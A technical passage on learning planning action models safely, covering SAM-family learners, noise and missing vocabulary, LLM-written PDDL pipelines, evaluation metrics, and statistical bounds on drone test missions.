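N-SAM permits an action only inside the convex hull of the states where the action succeeded, which is the smallest region that contains those states and every straight line between them. For a single number, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. If flights succeeded at 40, 70 and 90 percent battery, the learned model permits flights only between 40 and 90 percent. It excludes flights on a full battery, which an engineer would know are fine, because the recordings are consistent with a rule that the battery must not exceed 90 percent.

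With two numbers, the hull can also capture how they interact. Flights of 2 km at 40 percent battery, 2 km at 90 percent and 8 km at 90 percent form a triangle. The model permits a 5 km flight at 80 percent, which lies inside the triangle, but not one at 60 percent, which lies outside. Separate limits of 40 to 90 percent and 2 to 8 km would permit an 8 km flight at 40 percent, on which the drone could run out of power.

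The region that satisfies a set of linear inequalities is convex, so if it contains the recorded flights, it also contains every point between them. The proof depends on this convexity. If a drone flew well with light and heavy loads but a medium load made its frame vibrate dangerously, a model learned from the light and heavy flights would be unsafe because it would also allow medium loads.

SAM has a bound on the number of recordings it needs. Results from learning theory imply that no fixed number is enough for a safe learner to guarantee a useful model for all preconditions that compare two numbers, such as "the charge must cover the distance". Suppose the operators always charge the battery in proportion to the square of the distance. Their flights then lie on a curve where no point is inside the hull of the others, so however many flights they record, the model forbids the next one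 at a new distance. Preconditions that limit each number separately do not have this problem.

N-SAM also permits no flight until it has n + 1 recorded flight states in general position, where n is the number of numeric variables. This means two different values for one variable, three points not on a line for two, and four points not in a plane for three. With fewer states, the hull has no volume. Learning the effects requires the same number of states, because a weighted sum of n values plus a constant has n + 1 unknowns.

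An improved version, N-SAM\*, removes this requirement by working in fewer dimensions. Suppose payload is a third number, and the three flights above all carried a 1 kg camera. N-SAM needs a fourth flight and forbids flying until it has one. N-SAM\* adds the precondition that the payload is exactly 1 kg and uses the triangle for the other two numbers. After a single flight, it permits only an exact repetition of that flight. Several formulas for the effects may fit so few records, but they all predict the same result in the states that the model permits. Mordoch and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no safe learner can permit more from the same data.

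Even this best possible model can be very restrictive. In a benchmark about raising and lowering counters, N-SAM\* permitted 64 percent of the possible actions after 80 trajectories. PlanMiner, a learner without a safety guarantee, permitted all of them, but 17 percent of the actions it permitted were impossible.

The guarantee also does not cover rounding errors, and the experimenters ran the planners and the plan checker with a tolerance of 0.1. Their software could not compute hulls in more than eight dimensions, so in two domains they gave the learner a list of the quantities and products of quantities that each action used.

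### Wrong readings and hidden objects

One wrong reading can make SAM permanently delete a true precondition, so with noisy sensors, more data makes its model less safe. Suppose the anemometer wrongly reports wind at the destination in one of every thousand successful flights. The chance that SAM has deleted calm(to) is 42 percent after 544 flights and 93 percent after 2,717.

A learner that tolerates noise must let a few records contradict its model. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) does this with a neural network called DIAS. The network receives the state before and after each action and the action's name, but not the objects involved. For a drone flight, for example, it would have to infer which drone flew and between which sites. It assigns each literal a probability of being a precondition or an effect and adjusts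 these probabilities until it predicts the next states well. Literals with a probability above one half go into the final action model.

The researchers trained DIAS on 14 planning domains, first with correct data and then with an average of one to eight facts per step flipped at random in the training states. They tested each model on 500 states from each of three larger problems. The table gives the share of runs that passed, out of 140 without noise and 70 at each noise level. Runs that the researchers could not score count as failures.

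| Flips per step | No false predictions | No missed possibilities | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| 1 | 57% | 67% | 39% |
| 2 | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| 4 | 36% | 39% | 10% |
| 8 | 13% | 24% | 1% |

Results differed widely between domains, which the averages do not show. DIAS learned a delivery domain and a sliding-tile puzzle exactly in every run with up to two flips per step. With a single flip, it never learned Blocks-3, Driverlog, Logistics, Spanner or Visitall exactly, although it had done so in all or nearly all runs without noise. More training data improved results only for the delivery domain, out of five domains where the researchers tested this. DIAS never learned Blocks-3 or Logistics exactly at any training-set size tested.

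For safety, the kind of error matters more than the number of failed runs. In Visitall, every model with up to four flips was too strict, which prevents missions but causes no accidents. In Logistics and Spanner, every model with up to four flips allowed something false. Reiter and colleagues think the network probably dropped real preconditions because noise made them appear violated in a few percent of the records. In the drone model, the same error would remove the precondition calm(to).

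The same records can have two explanations. If 2 percent of successful flights show wind at the destination, the sensor may be wrong 2 percent of the time, or drones may be able to land in wind. SAM always produces a model that fits the second explanation. A noise-tolerant learner can produce one that fits the first, but without a proof that the model is right.

Camera data can be incomplete as well as wrong, because objects may be hidden from view. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* presents NeSyAM, a system that estimates the hidden states across a whole recording. If the gripper is out of view when a robot picks up a block, later images or the known final state can indicate that the robot was holding it. The researchers compared NeSyAM with an earlier system, ROSAME-I, in six visual domains. When nothing was hidden, NeSyAM identified every fact that an action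 actually requires or changes, but ROSAME-I scored better across all combinations of actions and facts. When objects were hidden, NeSyAM recovered the relevant facts more consistently than ROSAME-I, but the results across all combinations were mixed.

An irrelevant fact wrongly learned as a precondition only makes the model stricter, but one wrongly learned as an effect can make it unsafe, for example if the model predicts that inspecting a site calms the wind. NeSyAM also assumes that an action never makes true something that is already true, which the drone would violate by inspecting the same site again.

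### When the vocabulary lacks a fact

Suppose the engineers leave calm(site) out of the vocabulary. The company's pilots never fly in high wind, and all their recorded flights succeed. The log contains every remaining fact, every reading is correct, and Fly always has the same result. SAM learns that, to fly, the drone must be charged, at its departure site and not already at its destination, and perhaps that the destination must be uninspected. The learned model has no precondition about wind, so the planner sends a drone into a storm.

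SAM has carried out every step correctly, but the proof wrongly assumes that some true model exists in the chosen vocabulary. Whether a flight succeeds depends on the wind, so no list of preconditions about positions, batteries and inspections can be correct.

Collecting more of the same data cannot reveal the problem. Suppose the drones can fly in any weather in one world but crash in high wind in another. Since the pilots fly only on calm days, the recordings are the same in both worlds, however many flights they make. Any learner must therefore return the same model in both. A model that permits flights regardless of the wind is safe in the first world but unsafe in the second. Only a model that permits no flights is certain to be safe in both.

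Leaving wind out of the model even improves the usual signs of quality. The drone's two actions then have eight facts instead of eleven, and the number of trajectories in SAM's bound falls from 544 to 412. The model would also pass every test on held-out recordings, because the pilots made those flights on calm days too. It becomes dangerous only when the planner, rather than the pilots, starts to choose the flights.

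How a safe learner handles wind therefore depends on how the engineers represented it. If the recordings include the wind, the model rules out flights to windy sites. If the vocabulary includes wind but no recording shows it, the model rules out all flights. If the vocabulary omits wind, the model allows flights in any weather. When engineers suspect that wind matters but cannot measure it, listing it as unknown is safer than leaving it out, although the drone will then stay on the ground.

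Recordings of failed flights can expose the gap by contradicting the successful ones, but SAM does not use failures, and SAM+ would treat the wind's effect as random. Suppose it is windy on one day in ten and every flight on those days turns back. SAM+ learns that flights fail about 10 percent of the time and predicts that two attempts in a row both fail only 1 percent of the time. But if both attempts are on the same day, they both fail 10 percent of the time.

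The missing fact has to come from outside the recordings, either from an engineer who lists the hazards or from deliberate flights in conditions the pilots normally avoid.

### Learning by trial

Trials can also remove unnecessary preconditions. After the two flights described earlier, SAM's model of Fly had five preconditions. The drone could test four of them, each by attempting a flight that violates only that precondition. It cannot test the fifth, that the drone is away from its destination, because violating only that one would require being at two sites at once. Three of the four tests would fail, and two of those would put the aircraft at risk, one on a low battery and one in high wind. The fourth, a flight to an inspected site, would succeed and make the safe model more permissive.

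OHCAM, the learner in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, looks several actions ahead for the trials on which its competing hypotheses disagree most. It also tolerates noise, because a wrong prediction lowers the score of a hypothesis without eliminating it. The score is

α^c · ε^w,

where c is the number of conditions in the hypothesis, w is the number of wrong predictions, and α and ε are constants between 0 and 1. This ε sets the penalty for errors and has nothing to do with the ε in SAM's bound.

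With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, before any flight in wind, OHCAM gives a score of 1 to the hypothesis that Fly has no preconditions and 0.5 to the hypothesis that it requires a calm destination. It therefore ranks the hypothesis that lets drones fly in any weather higher, whereas SAM starts by assuming that Fly requires a calm destination. One failed flight in wind changes the scores to 0.1 and 0.5, and a second changes them to 0.01 and 0.5. If the anemometer then wrongly reports wind during a successful flight, the scores become 0.01 and 0.05. This reading would have made SAM delete calm(to), while OHCAM still ranks the correct hypothesis higher, but only because it had already observed failed flights.

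The researchers also tested OHCAM on two tasks with a Kinova Gen3 robot arm. In their plate-cleaning example, wiping with a dirty sponge makes the plate dirtier, and wiping a plate that has a soda can on it knocks the can off. The robot learns from these outcomes to move the can first and use the clean sponge. A robot arm can learn this way because these mistakes do little damage, but an equivalent mistake may destroy a drone.

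Tolerating noise also weakens the main sign that the vocabulary is missing a fact. Suppose the vocabulary omits wind, and the robot records 50 successful flights and two failures in states that match in every listed fact. A learner that requires consistency reports a contradiction. OHCAM keeps the hypothesis that Fly always works and treats both failures as noise, because that hypothesis made two wrong predictions and no condition on the listed facts can make fewer.

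## Action models written by language models

An operator without flight logs can describe the work to a language model and ask for an action model in PDDL. Vision-language models can also work from photographs or a recorded demonstration. Both kinds of model can create the predicates as well as the actions.

Early results were poor. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models of the GPT-4o generation without giving them examples or feedback. The best one reproduced about 32 percent of the reference problem files. Some errors were trivial, such as the Llama models writing ":preconditions" where PDDL requires ":precondition". The stronger language models of 2026 rarely make that kind of error when they have a syntax checker.

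### Knowledge from general training

A language model starts with an empty list of preconditions and adds those that its training makes likely, whereas SAM keeps each precondition until a successful flight contradicts it. The language model may therefore omit a true precondition, and no theorem rules this out. A good benchmark score does not bound these errors either, because the operator's application is not drawn at random from the benchmark.

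General training supplies knowledge that the logs lack. Texts about drones often mention wind, so a language model may write calm(to) even if the company never recorded the weather. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) measured this kind of knowledge on twelve competition domains with randomly added or deleted preconditions and effects. In one test, the language models were given only the damaged domain and had to infer from the names what each action should do. The best one, GLM 5.2, found 83 percent of the errors on average, and 93 percent of its proposed changes were correct. A symbolic repair program that used test plans and ignored the names found 41 percent of the errors, and 69 percent of its changes were correct.

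The symbolic program's repairs pass every test plan by construction. GLM 5.2's repairs passed 82 percent on average and only 6 percent in the worst domain. When the language models were also given the test plans, the best average rose to 92 percent, but the worst domain stayed at 6 percent. These domains are public, so the language models may have memorized some of the answers, which they could not do for an operator's own aircraft.

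### One pipeline, step by step

Most systems put the language model in a loop with automatic checks. Suppose the operator writes: "Drones fly between sites and inspect them. They need a charged battery." The language model returns the usual Inspect action and this version of Fly, which omits calm(to):

```
(:action fly
  :parameters (?d - drone ?from ?to - site)
  :precondition (and (at ?d ?from) (charged ?d))
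  :effect (and (at ?d ?to) (not (at ?d ?from))))
```

A typical pipeline then continues as follows:

1. **Syntax check.** A parser finds misspelt keywords, undeclared predicates and missing arguments. This Fly action is valid PDDL, so it passes.
2. **Attempt to plan.** A planner tries a sample mission. If Fly lacked the effect at(d, to), no drone could reach site B and the planner would report a failure. A missing precondition never causes such a failure, because every plan that works with calm(to) also works without it.
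3. **Comparison with the task.** A language model compares the plan with the operator's description. It could notice a plan that inspects B while the drone is still at A. Flying to B and inspecting it is exactly what the operator asked for, so the omission comes to light only if the reviewing language model raises the subject of wind unprompted. It may be the same language model that left wind out.
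4. **Trial execution.** The plan runs in a simulator or on the robot. This exposes the omission if the destination is windy and the simulator includes wind. In calm air the plan succeeds.
5. **Correction.** The language model receives the error messages and edits the PDDL, and the checks start again. If no message concerns wind, the action model stays as it is.

On a calm day, the faulty model passes every check.

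Planner feedback can also damage a correct model. Suppose the language model did include calm(to), but the sample mission goes to a windy site. The right answer is that no plan exists, yet a loop that runs until it finds a plan treats this as an error, which deleting calm(to) would remove. The loop in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) stops as soon as any of its planners solves one sample problem. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), when planning fails, the language model looks for preconditions that can never hold and proposes missing actions. It may also conclude that the task is impossible, so the outcome depends on how it diagnoses the failure.

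Problem files carry the same risk. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses planner errors to correct problem files for a fixed action model. In the paper's example, a delivery problem lacks a connection between two locations, and the language model adds it. A similar correction could add calm(B) to a drone's starting state even if no one has measured the wind.

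### What the success rates count

Three recent projects report success rates of about 90 percent or more, but the rates measure different things. Huang and colleagues built SPAR for drones. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) generates models for robot manipulation from a single demonstration. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name and a benchmark, NL-pddlgym, with 711 problems in 23 domains.

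| System | Input | Language models | Best result | Meaning of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Descriptions of the domain and each action | GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-Chat | 95.2% of 270 problems | A planner found a plan |
| PDDL-ART | One demonstration, a task description, action names | o3, GPT-5.5 | 93.3% of 60 trials | The plan matched the demonstrated task in simulation |
| PDDLCoder | Descriptions of the domain and problem, action names | Six open-weight models | 89.6% of 106 problems | The plan ran in a symbolic simulator and reached the goal |

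SPAR writes one action at a time. It finds a similar action in another domain to use as an example, then asks the language model which objects the action involves, what must be true of each and what changes. A syntax checker returns errors for the model to fix, and the researchers corrected by hand any that remained after the permitted number of attempts. The 95.2 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often the language model wrote valid PDDL unaided.

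Huang and colleagues also compared the generated models with reference models. They call a generated model feasible if its plans run in the reference model, and interpretable if the reference plans run in the generated model. A missing precondition can lower only feasibility, while an unnecessary precondition can lower only interpretability. Interpretability was consistently higher than feasibility, which suggests that the generated models more often allowed actions they should have forbidden than forbade actions they should have allowed. Compared with a basic prompt, step-by-step reasoning without similar examples let planners solve more problems but slightly lowered feasibility.

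PDDL-ART shows more directly how much trial execution adds. Its first stage checks the syntax, looks for a plan, compares the starting state with the first camera image and compares the plan with the task description. Its second stage runs the plan in simulation and matches each action to the most similar movement in the demonstration. A vision-language model then judges whether the action's preconditions and effects hold in both, using tools that measure distances and recall earlier facts. With GPT-5.5, the averages over six tasks were:

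| Checks | Planner found a plan | Plan matched the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 55% |
| First stage | 97% | 77% |
| Both stages | 95% | 93% |

The gap was widest when o3 wrote a model for changing an oil filter. After the first stage, the planner found a plan in all ten trials, but none of the plans was correct. The second stage raised the number of correct plans to six. But this stage evaluates only predicates already in the generated model, so it would never check calm(site) if that predicate were missing. Kamale and Berenson also warn that the vision-language model may misjudge a scene and change something that was right.

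In PDDLCoder, the language model chooses when to edit the PDDL files, run the planner or request a review of the plan. The reviewer, also a language model, reads the plan and the original description but not the PDDL. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, planners found plans for 104 of the 106 test problems, and 9 of those plans (9 percent) failed. Removing the reviewer raised the failures to 28 of 101 plans (28 percent).

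The result depends heavily on the language model. With Gemma 4 31b, 31 of 96 plans failed even with the reviewer, and Llama 4 Scout solved no problems because it rarely produced valid PDDL. The researchers ran each combination of problem and language model only once. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5 percent of the problems when it wrote plans directly, without an action model.

An example from Laule and colleagues shows how a working plan can come from a wrong model. A robot arm has to move coloured rings between pegs. The first generated model let the arm take a ring from underneath another, and the planner found an 11-step plan that relied on this. The reviewer pointed out that the arm would pick up the top ring instead. The language model then revised the action model to require every destination peg to be empty, and the new plan worked because there were five pegs and only four rings. The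 new rule is too strict. If each of the five pegs held a ring, it would prevent any rearrangement, although the real pegs can hold more than one ring. Laule and colleagues score only the plan and do not claim that the generated model matches the reference.

Liu and colleagues examined the models themselves by counting how many of the reference preconditions each one contained. Across ten competition domains, the models from DeepSeek-v4-flash contained 98 percent on average, and those from GPT-5-mini contained 99 percent. In Miconic, a domain about lifts, the models from DeepSeek-v4-flash lacked 7 percent of the preconditions on average, yet planners solved every test problem. This confirms that a model can have missing preconditions even when planners solve every problem, though the count does not show whether the missing ones were dangerous.

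### Advantages over learning from recordings

The strongest argument for using language models is that they need little data. PDDL-ART used one demonstration and PDDLCoder used none, while SAM's bound for the drone example was 544 trajectories. A language model can also write hazards into the action model that are missing from flight records because pilots have always avoided them. Starting from a generated draft saves the operator time, which can be spent testing the draft.

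Readable output is a weaker argument for using language models, because SAM also produces PDDL and its predicates usually have names that people chose. Readable names can also mislead, because nothing yet connects a generated predicate such as calm(site) to an anemometer.

Generating several action models helps only if someone can recognise the correct one. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), GPT-5-mini with feedback and search produced a correct model at least once for every domain tested. The researchers could measure this because they had reference models. An operator with a new application has several plausible drafts and no reference, and a planner may find plans with all of them. Generated PDDL is therefore useful as a draft, but a planner's ability to solve problems with it is not evidence that it is safe.

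### Vocabulary from the language model, preconditions from data

A hybrid could use each method for what it does better. The language model would list facts that might matter, such as wind, rain and obstacles, and sensors would record them. SAM would then learn the preconditions from the recordings.

Irrelevant predicates do little harm in this arrangement. Each additional predicate about a site adds two facts to Fly and one to Inspect, which raises SAM's bound by about 132 trajectories. Twenty such predicates would raise it from 544 to 3,180. Some would remain as unnecessary preconditions and block missions, but they would not make the model unsafe. A language model can therefore suggest predicates that may turn out to be irrelevant, whereas it has to get every precondition right when it writes a complete action model. The learned model will still lack any hazard that the language model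 fails to suggest, and the guarantee still requires correct readings, which a vision-language model could not ensure if it also judged the facts.

The best evidence for a hybrid comes from SkillWrapper, a system by Yang and colleagues in which GPT-5 proposes predicates and preconditions are learned from data. The system groups successful attempts by their effects and keeps the facts that were true before every attempt in a group. This resembles SAM, but SkillWrapper lacks SAM's guarantee because it ignores facts that were false before every attempt and discards small groups as noise.

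The researchers varied the source of the predicates in a simulated kitchen:

| Source of predicates | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, when recorded attempts conflict with the model | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-5, in batches from all the images | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| The simulator, with correct values | 79% | 22% | 42% |

Data made GPT-5's suggestions much more useful. The simulator's own predicates describe each state completely but did worse on hard and impossible problems, probably because the system's preconditions cannot require a predicate to be false, so a condition such as "nothing is on top" needs its own predicate. On the real robot arm the comparison was less clear. With predicates proposed in batches, the robot solved 27 percent of the problems in the learning scenes, against 77 percent with the full system.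 But a model that yields few plans also yields few false ones, and with these predicates the robot recognised 87 percent of the impossible problems, against 67 percent with the full system.

SkillWrapper finds most of its predicates through failed attempts, so an operator could lose a drone before the system added calm(site) to its vocabulary. *ExoPredicator* (2025) describes a system that starts from demonstrations instead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes candidate predicates, and the system keeps the subset that best helps a planner reproduce the successful demonstrations with little computation. If every demonstration took place in calm air, calm(site) would not improve any plan, so the system could drop it. A drone operator would do better to keep every proposed predicate that the sensors can record, because SAM would then retain calm(to) even if the pilots had flown only on calm days.

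## Measuring the errors of a learned model

The operator needs to know how far an action model departs from reality, whether a program learned it from flight records or a language model wrote it. Stern and colleagues sort researchers' scores for these models into three kinds: textual similarity to a reference model, accuracy of prediction, and success at solving problems. A model can score well on one kind and badly on another.

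### Three kinds of measure

Textual similarity compares the learned preconditions and effects with those in a reference model, which researchers treat as correct. Precision is the share of learned literals that also appear in the reference model. Recall is the share of the reference model's literals that the learner found.

Predictive accuracy is measured on a set of test states. For each state and action, the learned model predicts whether the action is possible (its applicability) and, if so, what it will change. For applicability, precision is the share of the actions the model allows that are possible, and recall is the share of the possible actions that the model allows. A missing precondition lowers textual recall and can lower applicability precision, so those are the two figures to watch for safety.

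Problem-solving measures evaluate a learned model by giving it to a planner. The solving ratio is the share of test problems for which the planner finds, within set time and memory limits, a plan that works in the environment. The false-plan ratio is the share for which it finds a plan that fails there. The planner finds no plan for the remaining problems.

Suppose a ridge separates the drone's depot from the sites it must inspect. The drone can reach them in two flights through a gap in the ridge, or in four flights around the end. It can fly only between linked places, so Fly needs a fourth precondition, link(from, to). The gap is windy and everywhere else is calm.

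The test set contains 100 proposed flights. Sixty are possible, and 20 of those lead to places that a drone has already inspected. Of the 40 impossible flights, one would enter the gap and 39 violate some other precondition. There are also ten test missions, each starting at the depot and requiring an inspection beyond the ridge. Three of them require the drone to return to the depot, the only place already inspected. Three learned models each get one precondition of Fly wrong:

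| Error in Fly | Textual precision | Textual recall | Applicability precision | Applicability recall | Missions solved | False plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "the drone is not at its destination" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 0 |
| Adds "the destination is not inspected" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |
| Omits calm(to) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |

The two models with an extra precondition have the same textual scores, but one error is harmless and the other prevents the drone from returning home. The model that omits calm(to) classifies 99 of the 100 flights correctly, yet every plan made with it fails because the shortest route goes through the gap.

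Only textual similarity needs a reference model, which operators rarely have. The other measures compare the learned model with the environment, so someone has to attempt actions there and record what happens. AMLGym, the software package that accompanies the work of Stern and colleagues, uses the reference model in place of the environment. An operator would have to replace the reference model with a simulator or a real drone.

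Predictive scores can also mislead when a model is very strict. By convention, an action that the model never allows gets a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, so a model that forbids everything has perfect applicability precision. Effects are scored only in states where both the model and the environment allow the action. A model can therefore have wrong effects without lowering its effect scores, as long as it forbids the action in every state where those errors would appear.

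### Four learners on twenty domains

Stern and colleagues used 20 domains from the learning tracks of the International Planning Competition. For each domain they generated ten training trajectories, in which a simulated agent followed a plan but took a random action 20 percent of the time. They generated 100 test trajectories the same way. They also used up to ten test problems, each of which a planner could solve within 60 seconds using the reference model.

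They compared SAM with three other learners. OffLAM can learn from recordings with gaps, while NOLAM and ROSAME can learn from noisy ones. The percentages here are averages over the 20 domains:

| Learner | Problems solved | False plans | Domains solved completely | Domains with false plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 80% | 0% | 13 | 0 |
| OffLAM | 90% | 10% | 18 | 2 |
| NOLAM | 75% | 5% | 12 | 1 |
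| ROSAME | 54% | 17% | 9 | 9 |

SAM produced no false plans, as expected from its safety proof, but it solved no problems in two domains, nomystery and tpp. Its models there kept unnecessary negative preconditions, like "the destination is not inspected" in the drone example. The nomystery model allowed 67 percent of the possible actions in the test states, but forbidding a single action can block every plan. The tpp model allowed only 27 percent. Tpp also violates SAM's assumption that each parameter of an action stands for a different object.

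OffLAM and ROSAME avoid this problem by assuming that no action has a negative precondition. The assumption is correct in all 20 domains, which gives them an advantage they might not have in other domains. If an engineer had described the drone's world with windy(site) instead of calm(site), Fly would require windy(to) to be false, and OffLAM could not learn that precondition.

OffLAM solved every problem in 18 domains and produced only false plans in the other two. One of these two was childsnack, where the task is to serve sandwiches to children. Its action descriptions refer to the kitchen by name instead of through a parameter. OffLAM uses only facts about an action's parameters, so it missed a precondition that involves the kitchen. In the test states, 92 percent of the actions that its model allowed were possible, but every plan included at least one impossible action.

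The other domain was goldminer, in which a robot digs towards gold with bombs and a laser. Stern and colleagues attribute the failure to an effect that never occurred in the training data, in which one action makes false a fact that a later action requires. Firing the laser at the gold fits this description, because it destroys the gold the robot needs to pick up. This effect may have been missing because the researchers' program went back and tried a different action whenever a random one made the problem unsolvable. A planner using OffLAM's model could therefore clear the last rock with the laser and then try to pick up gold that no longer exists.

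In the goldminer domain, OffLAM scored 1.00 for precision and recall on both applicability and effects, but all its plans failed. It had not observed one of the effects, and the test states did not reveal the error because they came from the same procedure as the training data. SAM had not observed the effect either, but it kept the corresponding negative literal as a precondition and solved every problem, even though only 39 percent of its preconditions matched the reference model.

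ROSAME's low scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on a drone. Its designers built it for noisy observations, but the comparison used clean ones. Stern and colleagues also did not tune its settings, which often matters for neural networks. Noisy recordings would probably have changed the ranking, since SAM cannot tolerate wrong readings.

The false-plan ratio can make an unreliable model look better than it is, because it counts false plans as a share of all problems, including those for which the planner found no plan. In barman, a domain about mixing drinks, the planner using ROSAME's models solved 4 percent of the problems and produced false plans for 38 percent, so about nine in ten of its plans would have failed when carried out.

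### Why average accuracy overstates reliability

A planner searches many possible routes for one that reaches the goal efficiently. It is likely to take a shortcut that the model wrongly predicts will work, whereas a route that the model wrongly predicts will fail only makes it go another way. Its plans therefore tend to pass through the places where the model is too optimistic, even if those places are rare in the test data.

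The ridge example shows how large the difference can be. The model without calm(to) correctly predicts about 99 percent of the test flights. If its errors were random, a two-flight plan would succeed about 98 percent of the time. But every mission has to cross the ridge, and the planner always chooses the gap because it is the shortest way. The test set contains few flights into the gap because it reflects how pilots fly, and they go round.

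More possible shortcuts give the planner more chances to find an error. Suppose a map has 100 shortcuts that are closed in reality, and the model shows each one as open with a probability of 1 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears open is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Stern and colleagues likewise conclude that a planner using a symbolic model can systematically visit badly modelled states if the model's errors make goals easier to reach. Most of the experimental evidence comes from neural world models, which predict the future as lists of numbers instead of symbolic facts. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found that predicting the next step accurately does not always go with good control. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) adds that a learning agent may seek out the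 few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

Where a model's errors lie can matter more than their average size. Wang, Fan and Huang tested this in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), using a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added noise to a perfect model, either to facts that affect the task, such as the key's position, or mostly to irrelevant details, such as a colour. Two of the resulting models had total errors within 1 percent of each other, but the agent reached the goal 97 percent of the time with one and 37 percent with the other. Changing the task changed which errors mattered. Similarly, an operator whose missions all stay on one side of the ridge would never notice that calm(to) was missing.

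The model with the most accurate predictions can be a poor choice for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version with the largest one-step error solved 80 percent of the problems, while the version with the smallest solved 26 percent. Three versions are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in how much past information they used.

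*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that planners exploit model errors. The researchers stopped a planner after each round of its search and carried out the best plan so far. In a task that required moving between two rooms, the success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The plan's predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds. On 61 problems, the researchers could compare a working early plan with a failing final one, and in every case the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan. Scores based on the model's predictions were little better than chance at telling the working plans from the failing ones.

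The effect varied across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that the planner had solved at some point, but in the other six it failed on at most 8 percent. Mislabelled positions in the training data also contributed to the failures in the two-room task. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that all the planners it compared were too optimistic by similar amounts, and finds no evidence that a planner guided by gradients exploited the model more than one that sampled plans at random. A more powerful search is therefore not always more dangerous, but an operator has to carry out the plans to find out whether it is.

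Problem-solving tests can expose these errors because the planner itself chooses the states, but they cover only the missions in the test set. Stern and colleagues included only problems that have a solution, so their false-plan ratio leaves out plans for impossible missions. If wind also closed the route round the ridge, the mission would be impossible, but a planner using the model without calm(to) would still return a plan. An operator should include impossible missions in the tests, as Yang and colleagues did with their robot arm.

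### What a number of test runs can show

Suppose a drone completes n test missions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the missions are independent, the probability of such a result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Missions without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
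|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A drone that fails on a quarter of its missions could thus still succeed in ten trials out of ten. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the figure for 20 runs as a warning about robot demonstrations. The same limit applies to the experiments in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, where a robot arm completed all ten tasks with magnetic blocks and all five cleaning tasks. Even if these tasks were independent samples of the arm's future work, the upper bounds on its failure rate would be 26 percent for the block tasks and 45 percent for the cleaning tasks.

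According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The operator has to fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will sometimes pass an unsafe drone by luck.

In practice, this method can't verify very low failure rates. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. That would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years.

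A proof can reduce the number of test runs needed by covering some of the cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this idea to software. If a proof covers every case except a share w, and the failure rate within that share is q, the total failure rate is w × q. Suppose a proof covers 99 percent of a drone's missions. To show a total failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the operator then only has to show that fewer than 1 in 10 of the remaining missions fail. That takes 29 successful runs instead of 2,995, all on missions the proof doesn't cover. These runs are enough only if the proof's assumptions hold for the drone, including the assumption that the vocabulary is complete.

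All these figures assume that the test missions come from the same distribution as the drone's later missions, with the same aircraft, planner and action model. If the operator retrains the model, the count of test missions starts again. Even tests that match the drone's use perfectly at first can stop matching it as conditions change after deployment.

Operators can just as easily overlook that missions flown on the same day share the same weather and so are not independent. Suppose it is windy on one day in ten and an operator flies 100 missions a day for ten days. The chance that all ten days are calm is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. The operator could then report 1,000 successful missions, with an apparent upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, without having tested the drone in wind. For failures that depend on the weather, the number of days matters more than the number of flights.

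### What simulation can add

A simulator makes thousands of runs practical and lets the operator test dangerous actions without losing aircraft. But the results describe the simulator, so they need to be corrected before the operator can apply them to the real drone.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, a method that runs a random sample of the test cases both in simulation and in reality. The average difference within these pairs measures the simulator's bias. For example, suppose 95 percent of 1,000 simulated missions succeed. The operator runs another 50 missions in both settings, and 98 percent succeed in simulation but 92 percent in reality. The corrected estimate is 95 + (92 − 98) = 89 percent. The more closely simulated and real results agree on individual missions, the more the simulated runs narrow the confidence interval.

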